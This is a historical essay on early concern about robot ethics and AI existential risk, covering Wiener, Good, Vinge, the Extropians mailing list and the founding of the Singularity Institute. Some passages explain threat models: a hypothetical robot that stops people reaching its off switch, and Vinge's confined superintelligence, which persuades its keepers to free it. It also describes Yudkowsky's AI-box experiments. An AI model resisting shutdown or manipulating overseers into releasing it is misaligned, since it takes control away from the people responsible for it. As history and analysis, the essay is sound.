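# Early concern about robot ethics and AI risk, and who came to take it seriously

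## Robot ethics, AI risk and how a worry becomes a field

People worried about robots and artificial intelligence (AI) before either existed. Through most of the twentieth century the warnings came from isolated writers and scientists and led to no institutions. Between about 1991 and 2012 two small networks formed. In one, futurists who had met online discussed what would happen if machines became far more intelligent than people. In the other, roboticists and philosophers considered the robots that were starting to be used outside factories, in homes, in hospitals and on battlefields. Today research on the dangers of AI has its own conferences, institutes and funders, and researchers argue over which dangers deserve attention and money.

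In these debates, "robot ethics" has had at least two meanings and "AI safety" at least three. People who use the same term do not always notice that they disagree.

### Three questions about a hospital robot

Robot ethics is the study of the moral duties of people who design, make and use robots. It covers questions such as whether a hospital should buy a robot to work nights on a ward, where it would bring medicines, help patients out of bed and talk to those who cannot sleep, and who is responsible if it drops someone. The Italian roboticist Gianmarco Veruggio, who publicly launched the name "roboethics" for the subject in 2004, listed the troubles he expected from robots among people in *Roboetica* (2015): lost jobs, lost privacy, missing laws, and psychological effects such as attachment to the machine or confusion between the real and the artificial. For example, a lonely patient might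 come to prefer the robot to the nurse.

Robot ethics also covers armed robots. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The military drones in Veruggio's lecture could take off, fly and land by themselves, but officially they fired only on human command, so they were not autonomous weapons. He wanted people to settle first whether a fully autonomous robot may ever kill a human, and only then to argue about when and how.

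The robot's designers have to decide beforehand how it will choose what to do if a patient on the ward refuses a prescribed pill. Machine ethics is the attempt to build machines whose own decisions follow moral rules or principles. The best-known rules of this kind are Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics, from 1942. The first forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. The second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the first. Applied literally, these laws might lead the robot to force the patient to swallow the pill.

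Veruggio calls this second subject "robot ethics", though most English speakers would use that phrase for the first. He argues that machine ethics depends on roboethics, because somebody has to work out what counts as acceptable behaviour before anyone can program it. He also holds that robots are tools, unaware of the choices their makers built in, so the makers keep the moral responsibility. In his view, only a hypothetical robot with a conscience and the freedom to choose could be a moral agent in its own right.

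AI existential risk is the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe. The night-shift robot poses no such risk; the fear concerns far more capable successors. The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini summarise the usual argument for it in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025). As AI systems become more capable, they will become more agentic, or able to carry out long sequences of actions towards distant goals without human supervision. Their goals are then likely to clash with human flourishing, for two reasons. The first is that resources help with almost any goal, so systems with different goals would all tend to accumulate them, which is called instrumental convergence. The second is that in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by reward, designers have specified rewards that did not capture what they wanted, and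 systems have learned goals other than the intended ones.

Suppose the hospital rewards its robot for reducing the number of recorded falls, and the robot learns to keep everybody in bed. A nurse notices and switches it off. A system with the same goal that could plan months ahead and control the hospital's records, purchasing and electricity would have a reason to make sure nobody could reach the switch, because it couldn't reduce falls once it was off. I. J. Good proposed that a machine able to design better machines would set off a rapid, repeated rise in intelligence. This "intelligence explosion" would leave people even less time to notice the problem.

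This argument requires a system that is good at pursuing goals, but the system need not be conscious. A sceptic can doubt that capability brings long-range agency, or that the goals would go wrong in ways people could not correct. Someone can also accept the whole argument and still think the patients' privacy is the more urgent problem, or work on machine ethics for years without thinking about extinction.

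### Two research communities and their changing names

AI safety is the research field and community that tries to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, above all catastrophic harm. AI ethics is the research field and community that studies harms such as bias, surveillance and unaccountable decisions. An AI ethics researcher might ask whether a hospital robot understands patients with foreign accents as well as it understands other patients. An AI safety researcher might ask whether a robot that behaved well in every test will still behave well when nobody is testing it. Both communities want AI to act in line with human values, but Roytburg and Miller (2025) argue in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* that safety researchers treat this as a problem of control and ethics researchers treat it as a problem of justice.

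These definitions are approximate, and people have reasons to dispute them. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that the boundaries of a discipline affect what its members read, whom they work with and which experts politicians listen to. They find that many safety researchers would accept a broad definition of AI safety as any work to reduce harm from AI, which would include work on bias and privacy. In practice, the same researchers often reserve the name for work on catastrophic risks from future systems. A third definition is that AI safety is a branch of safety engineering. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think the field should adopt the broad definition and apply it consistently, which is more a proposal for reform than a description of current usage.

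Other labels are used inconsistently too. Some writers use "AI safety", "ML safety" (for machine learning) and "AGI safety" (for artificial general intelligence, a system with abilities as broad as a human's) for the same field. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) observes that "AI alignment", the effort to make AI systems pursue what people actually value, sometimes names a third camp alongside AI safety and AI ethics and sometimes a part of both. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) dates most of the formal development of AI safety and AI ethics to the mid-2010s onward, so anyone who worried about these matters in 2004 had no such field to join.

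This also affects the numbers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, could collect AI ethics papers from two conferences that have run since 2018. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference entirely of its own, so they built that half of their collection from an earlier dataset and the output of 35 laboratories and individual researchers. *Whose Safety?* (2026) uses language models to sort papers into the two fields. It calls the result that research on race counts as ethics "partly true by construction", because its definitions place most work on social bias in language models under ethics.

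Transhumanism and effective altruism both recur in the history of AI safety. Transhumanists favour using technology to extend human abilities and lifespan far beyond present limits, and they were an audience for early talk of superhuman machines. Effective altruists use evidence and reasoning to find where money and work do the most good. Roytburg and Miller say the movement has heavily influenced the direction of AI safety.

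### The steps from worry to field

Sociologists who study how new fields arise give good ideas a smaller role than most scientists would. In *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, Frickel and Gross (2005) treat intellectual change as something close to a social movement. They propose that a movement is more likely to emerge when high-status people are already unhappy with the prevailing ideas. It is more likely to succeed if it has money and jobs, places where members repeatedly meet potential recruits, and a way of presenting its ideas that fits what people in the field already care about. In *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements* (2014), Frickel told Luke Muehlhauser that new ideas are necessary but not sufficient, because the ideas that win have champions who build alliances. Muehlhauser had a practical interest in how movements succeed, since at the time he ran the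 Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group devoted to the dangers of superhuman AI.

He later looked for answers in history, on behalf of the grant-maker then called the Open Philanthropy Project. In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, Muehlhauser (2017) chose cases partly because they resembled research on AI risk as it stood in 2016. The case he studied most closely was bioethics, the study of moral questions in medicine and biology, which shows one way a private worry can become a field.

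For a worry to become a field, someone has to state it publicly. At conferences in the early 1960s, scientists admitted that the new medicine and biology troubled them, and people who shared their unease could meet there and find they were not alone. Theologians and philosophers who took up the questions began to call themselves bioethicists. The name helped, because a foundation can fund "bioethics" far more easily than a vague unease about heart transplants. Muehlhauser estimates that the field received $10 million to $20 million from the late 1960s through the 1970s, and this money paid for posts. The Kennedy Institute of Ethics, which opened in 1971, had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students within three years.

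High-status outsiders then accepted bioethics. Government commissions and courts needed experts on medical ethics, and bioethicists had already studied the subject. In 1972, none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84 percent of medical schools did.

The bioethicists were also lucky to face little competition from the American medical profession. The historian Robert Baker, whom Muehlhauser follows here, argues that the American Medical Association had left ethics to each physician's conscience for decades, so nobody was defending the profession's authority over the subject. In Europe, medical societies had kept that authority, and aspiring bioethicists remained second-tier. A movement's fortunes can depend heavily on whether an established profession already claims its subject.

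In campaigning, an issue entrepreneur is a person or small group that tries to persuade others to treat a neglected problem as important. A gatekeeper organisation is a well-connected body whose decision to adopt an issue leads other groups to take it up. In World Politics Review's *The Politics of Advocacy*, the political scientist Charli Carpenter gives autonomous weapons as an example of both. Entrepreneurs lobbied over the weapons for years while large organisations paid little attention. Once Human Rights Watch, one of those organisations, took the lead, groups that had avoided the issue joined readily.

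If enough of these steps succeed, the result may be an epistemic community, a network of people who share values, ways of judging knowledge claims and a policy aim. Peter Haas gave the term its standard form in *Introduction: Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination* (1992). In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Ahmed and colleagues apply it to AI safety and argue that the field's members sustain one another through web forums, career advice, forecasting and prize competitions. Haas had in mind professionals whose expertise was already recognised, whereas a young field must first win that recognition.

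A worry can fail to become a field at any step. People may read a warning in a book without organising around it. Organisers may not find a funder, and a funded group may train people for jobs that don't exist. Even a serious harm evidently does not always lead to a campaign. Carpenter (2007), in *Studying Issue (Non)-Adoption in Transnational Advocacy Networks*, studied a human rights problem that had attracted little advocacy, the stigma against children born of wartime rape.

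Cryonics got further and then stuck. Its practitioners freeze the dead in the hope that future medicine will revive them, and they have had a name, organisations and some philanthropic money since the 1960s, yet by Muehlhauser's count only about 250 people had entered cold storage. Its advocates courted the press before they had done much science and spoke dismissively of cryobiologists, the scientists nearest to them. The cryobiologists answered with boundary work, the effort by members of a field to mark some people or claims as scientific and others as outside science. They called the cryonicists frauds, changed the bylaws of their societies to keep them out and threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels. (A cryonicist wrote the history that reports all this, so it may be one-sided.)

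A group that outsiders will not accept can also try to work without them. Researchers worried about existential risk from AI built their own intellectual ecosystem, and Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* suggests that they avoided some of academia's problems and perhaps lost some of its strengths.

### Explaining a belief and refuting it

Some of the agreement within a field may come from homophily, the tendency of people to work with others who resemble them or share their views. Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1 percent of the co-author links in their network of safety and ethics researchers connected researchers in the same community. Colleagues who mostly hear each other can agree for years without meeting a good objection, so their agreement can look like stronger evidence than it is.

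A selection effect is a distortion that arises when the people observed differ systematically from those who are not. A poll at an AI safety workshop would find a great deal of fear because people who aren't afraid of AI tend not to attend. Histories of fields have the same weakness. Muehlhauser chose his cases partly by whether good sources existed, and a movement that ended after two meetings probably left none. The steps above therefore describe how some fields grew, but nobody has shown that following them makes a field grow.

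A social explanation for a belief does not show that the belief is false. Suppose the nurses' union says that the ward robot is dangerous. The nurses also fear for their jobs, and this may fully explain why they went looking for faults. We would still have to test the robot's grip and read the accident log to find out whether it drops patients. The manufacturer has a motive too, so its denials need the same check.

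Frickel's example was the American dispute over climate change. Those who deny the problem organised first, and climate scientists then organised in response. His theory covers both sides equally well, so it cannot be used to judge which side is right about the climate.

A social explanation for a belief can still weaken the evidence that comes from people holding it. If the union would have called any robot dangerous, its warning about this one is not evidence that the robot is dangerous. Likewise, if someone showed that people fear AI catastrophe only because their friends do, the number of clever people who fear it would no longer be a reason to think they are right. The argument about agency and resources would be unaffected. Researchers' dismissals of the danger are also weaker evidence if their reputations or shares depend on AI going well.

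An idea's merits may also affect how its field fares. Muehlhauser paired cryonics with molecular nanotechnology, a proposal to use tiny machines to build things atom by atom. Advocates of both irritated scientists in neighbouring fields, and neither field made much progress. He suspected that these bad relations had held both fields back, but he was very uncertain and allowed that doubts about feasibility might be the whole explanation. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a field failed because established scientists rejected it or because its technology was impossible.

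## Separate warnings that founded no community, 1863 to 2000

In June 1863 a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed "Darwin among the Machines", a pseudonymous letter by Samuel Butler, a young English sheep farmer who later became a novelist. Butler applied Charles Darwin's theory of evolution, then less than four years old, to machinery. He wrote that machines were improving far faster than any animal, so people were creating their own successors, which would one day keep humans much as humans keep horses. He recommended destroying every machine immediately.

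It is hard to say how seriously Butler meant this. He reworked the idea in *Erewhon* (1872), a satirical novel about a country that has outlawed its machines. Some reviewers read those chapters as mocking Darwin, which Butler denied. As far as anyone knows, no reader tried to organise a group in response to the warning.

*TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of society-wide risks from AI, credits fiction with recognising the danger first, and names Butler and the Czech writer Karel Čapek. In Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", from the Czech for forced labour, artificial workers rebel and kill nearly everyone. Other writers copied the plot for decades. Isaac Asimov was tired of it by the time he wrote the Three Laws, which gave his robots safeguards like those engineers build into other tools.

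Alan Turing, the British mathematician who had laid the theoretical foundations of the computer, applied Butler's fear to machines that people might build. In a 1951 lecture to a discussion group in Manchester, he argued that machines able to learn would soon outstrip human powers, since they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He said people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, as in *Erewhon*, but he offered no safeguard. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) quotes his admission of the year before that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his views on thinking machines. He defended conjectures anyway, because they suggest useful lines of research. When he died in 1954, his conjecture about machines taking control had not yet led to any research.

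### Wiener's argument and Samuel's refutation

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had worked on the control of anti-aircraft guns during the Second World War. In 1948 he gave the name "cybernetics" to the study of control and communication in animals and machines, and he soon began warning the public. According to Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer*, the New York Times asked him in 1949 for an essay on the coming machine age. The editor turned down two drafts and then proposed merging them. Wiener declined, so the essay did not run. He had predicted in it that machines would do what people asked rather than what people ought to have asked.

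Wiener gave the full argument in a lecture in December 1959, and *Science* published it the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). He began by attacking the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine except what people have put in. Those who believe this tend to assume that people can always step in and change what the machine is doing.

His counterexample was a program at IBM that played checkers. It scored each possible move by weighing factors such as the value of captured pieces and the mobility of those left. From time to time it reviewed past games and changed the weights to fit the games it had won. After 10 to 20 hours it could beat the man who had programmed it, sometimes with tactics nobody had foreseen. Wiener granted that people might in principle understand everything such a machine did, but he thought they might need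 longer to understand it than the machine needed to finish the job.

An operator can stop a machine in time only if he has a switch and knows when to use it. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who has sound muscles but cannot stand because he cannot feel the position of his body. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output might bankrupt its owner with unsold bottles before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A machine trained on war games might win a nuclear war on points but lose the country if the rules for victory left out something the country wanted.

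Wiener wrote that if people cannot correct a machine once it is running, they had better be quite sure that its purpose is the one they really desire "and not merely a colorful imitation of it". The hospital robot that prevents falls by keeping everybody in bed has such an imitation as its purpose.

Wiener's argument from speed would hold even for a machine with no desires of its own, but another of his arguments perhaps would not. He wrote that people want a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together, so Butler's catastrophe comes nearer as machines improve. The analogy to slavery is loose, because a Greek philosopher enslaved to a dull Roman master had desires of his own before he outwitted anyone, and a machine might have none.

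Arthur Samuel of IBM, the programmer who had lost to the checkers machine, published a refutation in *Science* in September 1960. In the central passage, quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie, has no will, and, apart from occasional malfunctions, outputs nothing that has not been put into it. He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules the programmer laid down.

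This answers the slave comparison fairly well, because a machine that wants nothing has no reason to resist its master. It barely addresses the argument from speed. Someone who supplies every rule can still fail to foresee what follows from the rules, as Samuel had seen with his own checkers program. The bottle manufacturer himself gave the order to maximise production. Wiener located the trouble in the subsidiary intentions, because the steps that a machine derives from "win the war game" may include some that no general would have approved. A contributor to Creative Computing (1977) called it wrong to conclude that a programmer can accurately predict what his program will do.

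A better reply from Samuel would have been that Wiener's conclusion holds only where people can't efficiently interfere, whereas the owner of a bottle factory can count his stock every week. Wiener's argument is much stronger for missiles than for bottle factories. How far it applies to any other machine depends on how fast and how irreversibly that machine acts, an empirical question that neither man could settle in 1960.

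Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man", and his view had not softened nearly twenty years later. In draft comments on a paper Wiener wrote in the early 1950s, Samuel (1981) complained of an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation and judged the fears largely unjustified. Wiener's paper was much calmer, which Samuel attributed to Wiener's belief at the time that computers would always be severely limited. Samuel thought that belief mistaken, since new chips were quickly closing the gap with the brain, yet he kept the calm conclusion that Wiener had based on it. No learning machine had started a war by 1981, but this was weak evidence against the fears because none had been put in charge of missiles.

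### Good's ultraintelligent machine

I. J. Good was a British statistician who had broken codes alongside Turing during the Second World War. In 1965 he published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* in a yearbook for computer specialists. The argument in it, which Burden et al. quote, takes only a few lines:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
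2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. An "intelligence explosion" would then follow, and human intelligence would be left far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Anyone who accepts the definition has to accept the third line. The step from there to an explosion is shakier, although Good thought it would follow "unquestionably". Each machine has to be enough better at design than the last to overcome the growing difficulty of the next improvement. If every improvement takes twice as much thought as the one before and adds only a little ability, progress becomes very slow. Designers also need factories and experiments, which greater intelligence may not speed up much.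 In 2009, a panel of AI researchers was still sceptical of the explosion. The argument also does not show that anyone can build the first ultraintelligent machine, though Good thought it more likely than not that someone would do so before the century ended.

The condition about docility requires the machine to be docile already when people ask it how to control it, so they would have to solve at least part of the problem without its help. If Wiener was right that intelligence and subservience conflict, the condition gets harder to meet as the machine becomes more intelligent, and so more useful.

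Good opened his paper by declaring that human survival depended on building the machine early. In 1970, however, he wrote that he hoped people would have thoroughly discussed the implications and safeguards by 1980. He wanted an association to do this, but none followed. Vernor Vinge drew heavily on Good's argument in a 1993 essay.

### Weizenbaum, Moravec and Joy

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a 1966 program that imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning people's statements back into questions. To his dismay, people confided in it, and some psychiatrists thought such programs might one day treat patients. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that computers ought not to do certain things, whether or not anyone can program them to. He thought a judge or a therapist has to understand people from having lived as one of them, and that more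 computing power doesn't supply that understanding.

Wiener would have had much less to fear from an obedient machine whose owners had chosen its purpose well. Weizenbaum would still have objected to using it as a judge, and the better it worked, the less likely people would have been to remove it. He worried about what people would willingly hand over to machines, so a reliable off switch would not have reassured him. Someone who fears losing control of machines can spend a career on better controls, but Weizenbaum was asking his colleagues to leave some uses of computers alone. Samuel had written in 1962 of problems that "should, in all justice, be delegated to machines", which is close to the attitude Weizenbaum was attacking.

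Weizenbaum's colleagues responded, mostly with irritation. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", wrote in a draft review that the book owed much of its rhetoric and politics to the New Left. Weizenbaum replied, and McCarthy responded with *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate* (1976).

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made much the same forecast as Butler and welcomed it. In *Mind Children* (1988) he expected robots with human intelligence to be common within about fifty years and then to supplant humanity, and he thought of them as offspring who would outdo their parents. This was hardly a warning, but it alarmed Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, who published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired* magazine in April 2000. Joy argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology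 and robotics shared a danger because their products might copy themselves. Making these products might also require only knowledge, without rare materials or huge plants, so a small group could do what had once taken a state. He asked scientists to give up the most dangerous lines of research. The essay received wide press coverage and many rebuttals, but no organisation came out of it.

### Why no lasting group formed

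These writers sometimes read one another. Turing and Wiener both cited Butler, and Joy cited Moravec. But they worked in different disciplines and wrote for different audiences: newspaper readers, a Manchester discussion group, subscribers to *Science*, computer specialists, and readers of *Wired*. A reader persuaded by Good's paper in 1965 had nobody to write to except Good. Frickel and Gross argue that a movement needs places where members repeatedly meet recruits, and no such places existed.

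Citations did not always lead later readers to these warnings. In *Norbert Wiener's Paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, a member of the online forum LessWrong remarked on how strongly the 1960 article overlapped with what people there had been saying about AI risk. Evidently not everyone on the forum thought of Wiener as a founder.

Wiener had at least looked for allies. He considered the labour unions but found their officials "totally unprepared" for the larger questions that automation raised, as he wrote in a text reprinted in Radical Notes' *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*. In the end he chose publicity. IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2017) quotes his memoir on the decision to move from the greatest secrecy to "the greatest publicity" about the dangers. In a later book he addressed people interested in science and religion. These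 efforts spread his warning widely but did not create a group that people who agreed with him could join.

They would also have had little to work on. Burden et al. describe the twentieth-century ideas as speculative, lacking both the formal framework and the observations to support such large claims. A young mathematician who believed Good had no theorem to try to prove, no machine to test and no paid position. The machines also developed slowly. Samuel noted in 1981 that the automatic factory, which Wiener had written about some thirty years earlier, had still not fully arrived, partly because people had not understood how much even menial factory work depends on sight.

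Bioethics was taking shape in the same years, but the scientists who were uneasy about medicine had hospitals full of patients about whom somebody had to make a decision, while nobody had to decide anything about an ultraintelligent machine.

People who feared machines in the 1960s had more pressing ones to worry about than robots or AI. *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (Hong, 2004) describes a widespread fear that technology was out of control, much of it about nuclear weapons. A president had two or three hours to recall bombers before they passed the point of no return, but only a few minutes to decide whether to launch missiles, which nobody could recall. Residents of Pomona, California, found that test launches opened their automatic garage doors, and worried that opening the doors might launch the missiles.

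Automation also brought people together, but mainly over jobs. Thirty-four prominent Americans, including the chemist Linus Pauling, signed *The Triple Revolution*, a statement that mainly analysed automation and unemployment. *Modern Age* reported that more than five hundred newspapers and magazines had discussed the statement within a year. In the 1980s some computer scientists formed Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility out of concern about the use of computers in nuclear war. The group named an award after Wiener and gave it to Weizenbaum in 1988.

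The association with fiction probably did some harm. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), which introduced the subject to readers of *Fortune*, began with the sorcerer's apprentice, Frankenstein's monster and the androids of science-fiction magazines. Good found it curious that people so seldom made his point outside science fiction. Burden et al. report that even Martin Rees, an astronomer who was himself worried about human survival, placed Vinge and the futurist Ray Kurzweil at or beyond the edge of "the visionary fringe". But the association with fiction can't have been enough to keep a group from forming, since campaigners against nuclear weapons organised even though nuclear war was the subject of *Dr. Strangelove* and *Fail-Safe*.

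### Whether low status was the cause

Wiener was a prominent figure, so obscurity does not explain why his warnings founded no community. TIME's *Come the Revolution* called him a prophet to whom hard-headed businessmen listened. In May 1959, months before the lecture that became his article, the New York Times ran the headline "Mankind Warned of Machine Peril", which Hong cites. In an interview with U.S. News & World Report, *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, he agreed that computers might get the upper hand, and blamed intellectual laziness. He was famous enough for *Harper's* to print a poem in 1961 about machines making "mincemeat of Wieners". Joy, whose standing in the computer industry was as high as anyone's, also got a hearing.

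Wiener's and Joy's status brought them attention, but no group formed around their warnings. Frickel and Gross claim only that discontent among high-status people makes a movement more likely to emerge, so these two failures don't refute them. The field in which a person has status also matters. Wiener was a great man in mathematics and cybernetics, but the people building thinking machines had set up a separate field. McCarthy later recalled choosing the name "artificial intelligence" partly to avoid having either to accept Wiener as a guru or to argue with him. Joy had made his name in software and computer systems, not in AI or robotics, and he was asking researchers in other fields to stop their work.

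Low status may still have kept others from being heard. Later writers looking for forerunners find someone as famous as Turing far more easily than an unknown engineer who wrote a letter to a trade journal. If there were dozens of such engineers, this selection effect would hide the cases in which obscurity alone explained why a warning founded no community.

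## The online futurists who organised around AI catastrophe, 1991 to 2012

In 1991 the Extropy Institute, a Californian transhumanist group led by the philosopher Max More, opened an email list that let anyone persuaded by Good's paper write to more people than Good could. The group's members had coined "extropy" as an opposite to entropy, the tendency of things to run down. They wrote to one another about cryonics, nanotechnology, copying minds into computers, and machines much cleverer than people.

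Most of the list's regulars seem to have looked forward to superhuman machines, and nobody had set it up to prevent a catastrophe. The Observer's *The Tommorow People* (1995) introduced British readers to people who discussed immortality and wormholes and never looked down, because "Down isn't an Extropian direction". By 2000, one of the regulars had helped to found an institute for making superhuman machines safe.

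Almost everyone who has written this history had a stake in it. Luke Muehlhauser published his account in 2012, while he was executive director of the Singularity Institute, and apologised in it for giving his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky more room than anyone else. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024) is more critical, and Émile Torres is a former supporter of the movement who now campaigns against it. Both histories trace organised concern about AI catastrophe to transhumanists who met online in the 1990s. They agree on this despite very different sympathies, so it is probably right.

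### Vinge's case against containment

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, probably did more than anyone else to start the discussion. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) told a NASA-sponsored symposium that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He called this the Singularity, a point past which existing ways of predicting the future stop working. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

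Vinge accepted Good's argument for an intelligence explosion but thought Good had avoided its most disturbing consequences. He could think of two ways to keep the resulting machine docile, and he rejected both.

Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised nanotechnology, had suggested confining the machine and examining its results before using them. Vinge asked his audience to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. A year of the prisoner's thought would take about half a minute of the masters' time. Vinge argued that over some years the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that would also set him free.

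The other method was to build rules into the machine, as Asimov had done in his stories. Vinge expected that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine clearly less able, so competitors would build more dangerous machines. He thought competition would also defeat legal bans, because a country that outlawed such machines would only ensure that someone else got them first.

The story of the prisoner assumes that the masters act on advice they can't check. If they asked only for mathematical proofs, which a simple program can verify, the prisoner would have much less opportunity to influence them. He would also be much less useful, and a rival who let a prisoner say more might overtake them. So the case against confinement also depends on competition, and whether competition would overwhelm every restraint is a question about governments and companies more than about machines. Governments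 have kept up bans on human cloning, for example, although a cloned baby gives nobody a military advantage.

Yudkowsky later tried a version of the prison argument on volunteers. He played a captive AI in a text conversation, and the volunteer played a gatekeeper determined not to release it. *Timeline of AI safety* lists two such experiments in 2002 and one in 2005, and the gatekeeper let the AI out each time. Yudkowsky later reported losing two further attempts. At most, the results suggest that a clever person can sometimes talk someone into doing what they had resolved not to do. Outsiders can't judge whether the same words would have worked on a trained guard, because Yudkowsky kept the conversations secret.

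Vinge allowed that the Singularity might never come. If single neurons did far more computing than most people believed, the computers of 1992 might be ten orders of magnitude short of a brain. In that case, he expected progress in hardware to level off in the early 2000s, before machines could match the brain.

### Who was on the list

In August 1998 Robin Hanson, an economist who had worked on AI at Lockheed and NASA, announced an attempt to get Vinge's idea properly criticised. He had asked 34 people for comments of up to 1,500 words (Hanson 1998, *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion*). Thirteen wrote something, Vinge replied, and in September the whole list argued about it for two weeks.

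Hanson's *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* names 34 people, including Hanson himself, and the names give some idea of the company that the list's members kept, or hoped to keep. They include the AI researchers Marvin Minsky and Hans Moravec, the physicist Freeman Dyson, the economist Hal Varian, several science-fiction novelists, and Good, who 28 years earlier had called for an association to discuss the problem. Only one of the 34, Gayle Pergamit, was a woman.

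This was one man's guest list, and it may not resemble the ordinary subscribers. Figures for the number of subscribers and their ages, jobs, sex and countries are missing, but messages survive. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* first held 130,000 messages and later 256,000. An index page headed *Extropians* lists 1,633 messages in a single folder, apparently for August 2000, which would be more than fifty a day. The subject lines include anti-aging, Ebola, a cryonicist's posts and the 1999 Darwin Awards. A few dozen energetic correspondents could have written a large share of the messages, so these counts don't show how many people took part.

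The members who later became known were mostly young men with technical interests, and their credentials varied widely. Yudkowsky joined as a teenager and never went to university. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosophy student, joined in 1995, aged about 22. Hanson was in his thirties and took a doctorate at Caltech in 1997. Anders Sandberg wrote from Sweden, and two of the people Hanson invited, Damien Broderick and Mitchell Porter, were Australian. The first reasonably firm demographic figures come from a successor community, the forum LessWrong. About 1,090 of its readers answered a survey in 2011. Roughly nine in ten were men, and the average age was about 27.

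Libertarian politics were common among these futurists. In a 2007 exchange on the blog Amor Mundi, whose motto is *Using Technology to Deepen Democracy*, a commenter who defended concern about AI agreed that libertarians and followers of Ayn Rand were prevalent among transhumanists, and found them frustrating. The commenter did not share those ideologies and so was "relatively uninterested" in criticism of concern about AI risk that was really criticism of libertarians.

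Members argued at length, often about definitions. In his comment for Hanson, Bostrom separated three meanings of "singularity": very fast progress, the arrival of superintelligence, and a future that nobody can predict. He argued against the third because people who believed it would have no reason to try to make things go well. The novelist David Brin thought a singularity very likely, but he placed the idea in a long line of dreams of transcendence, alongside Marxism and eugenics, and observed that such dreams often come with contempt for ordinary society.

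Vinge answered his commentators by repeating that superhuman intelligence was a plausible outcome if technical progress continued for a few more years, and that it would bring kinds of progress harder to understand than any before. These claims are much weaker than announcing the end of the human era.

Hanson was only partly satisfied. He complained that discussions broke up into lists of possibilities, with no single view getting enough criticism. Yudkowsky (1998) quoted this complaint in *Re: Singularity* and answered that he didn't see the problem. In another message with the same heading, he wrote that Vinge had noticed the Singularity rather than invented it. He wanted to talk about "*Earth's* Singularity", while Hanson wanted to talk about Vinge's concept. A believer can easily adopt Yudkowsky's position and find it hard to give up, because if the Singularity is a fact about the world,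 a critic who refutes Vinge's description has only shown that Vinge described it badly.

Hanson afterwards published a selection of fifteen posts by just eight people (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). Still, the list gave this small group opponents who had read the same essay and would answer by the next morning, an advantage Good and Wiener never had.

### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

Yudkowsky read a book about transhumanism at eleven. Some years later he read a passage by Vinge, who wrote that extrapolation breaks down once people create intelligences greater than their own. He remembered thinking "Yep. He's right" and knowing that he would spend the rest of his life on this.

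At first that meant making it happen sooner. On 28 November 1996, aged 17, Yudkowsky wrote to a stranger whom *Fortune* had interviewed about nanotechnology. He said that several Extropians had talked of inviting this person to join them but that nobody had, because "actually DOING something is apparently foreign to these people", so he was sending the invitation himself (Yudkowsky 1996, *Nanotechnology*). His essay "Staring into the Singularity", published the same year, made him well known on the list.

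Hanson's exercise pushed him towards the details. He thought that More's comment on Vinge underestimated how unlike a person an AI would be, and he began a draft called "Coding a Transhuman AI", which had grown to a great length by 2000. Around then he also wrote a plan for reaching the Singularity and started a list of his own, SL4. In May 2000, at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, he discussed founding an institute with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel. The three set up the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence on 27 July. (Beard and Torres give the year as 2005, which is a mistake.)

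The institute's founders meant to build an AI themselves. Until 2006, according to *Timeline of AI safety*, the institute told the American tax authorities that its purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence".

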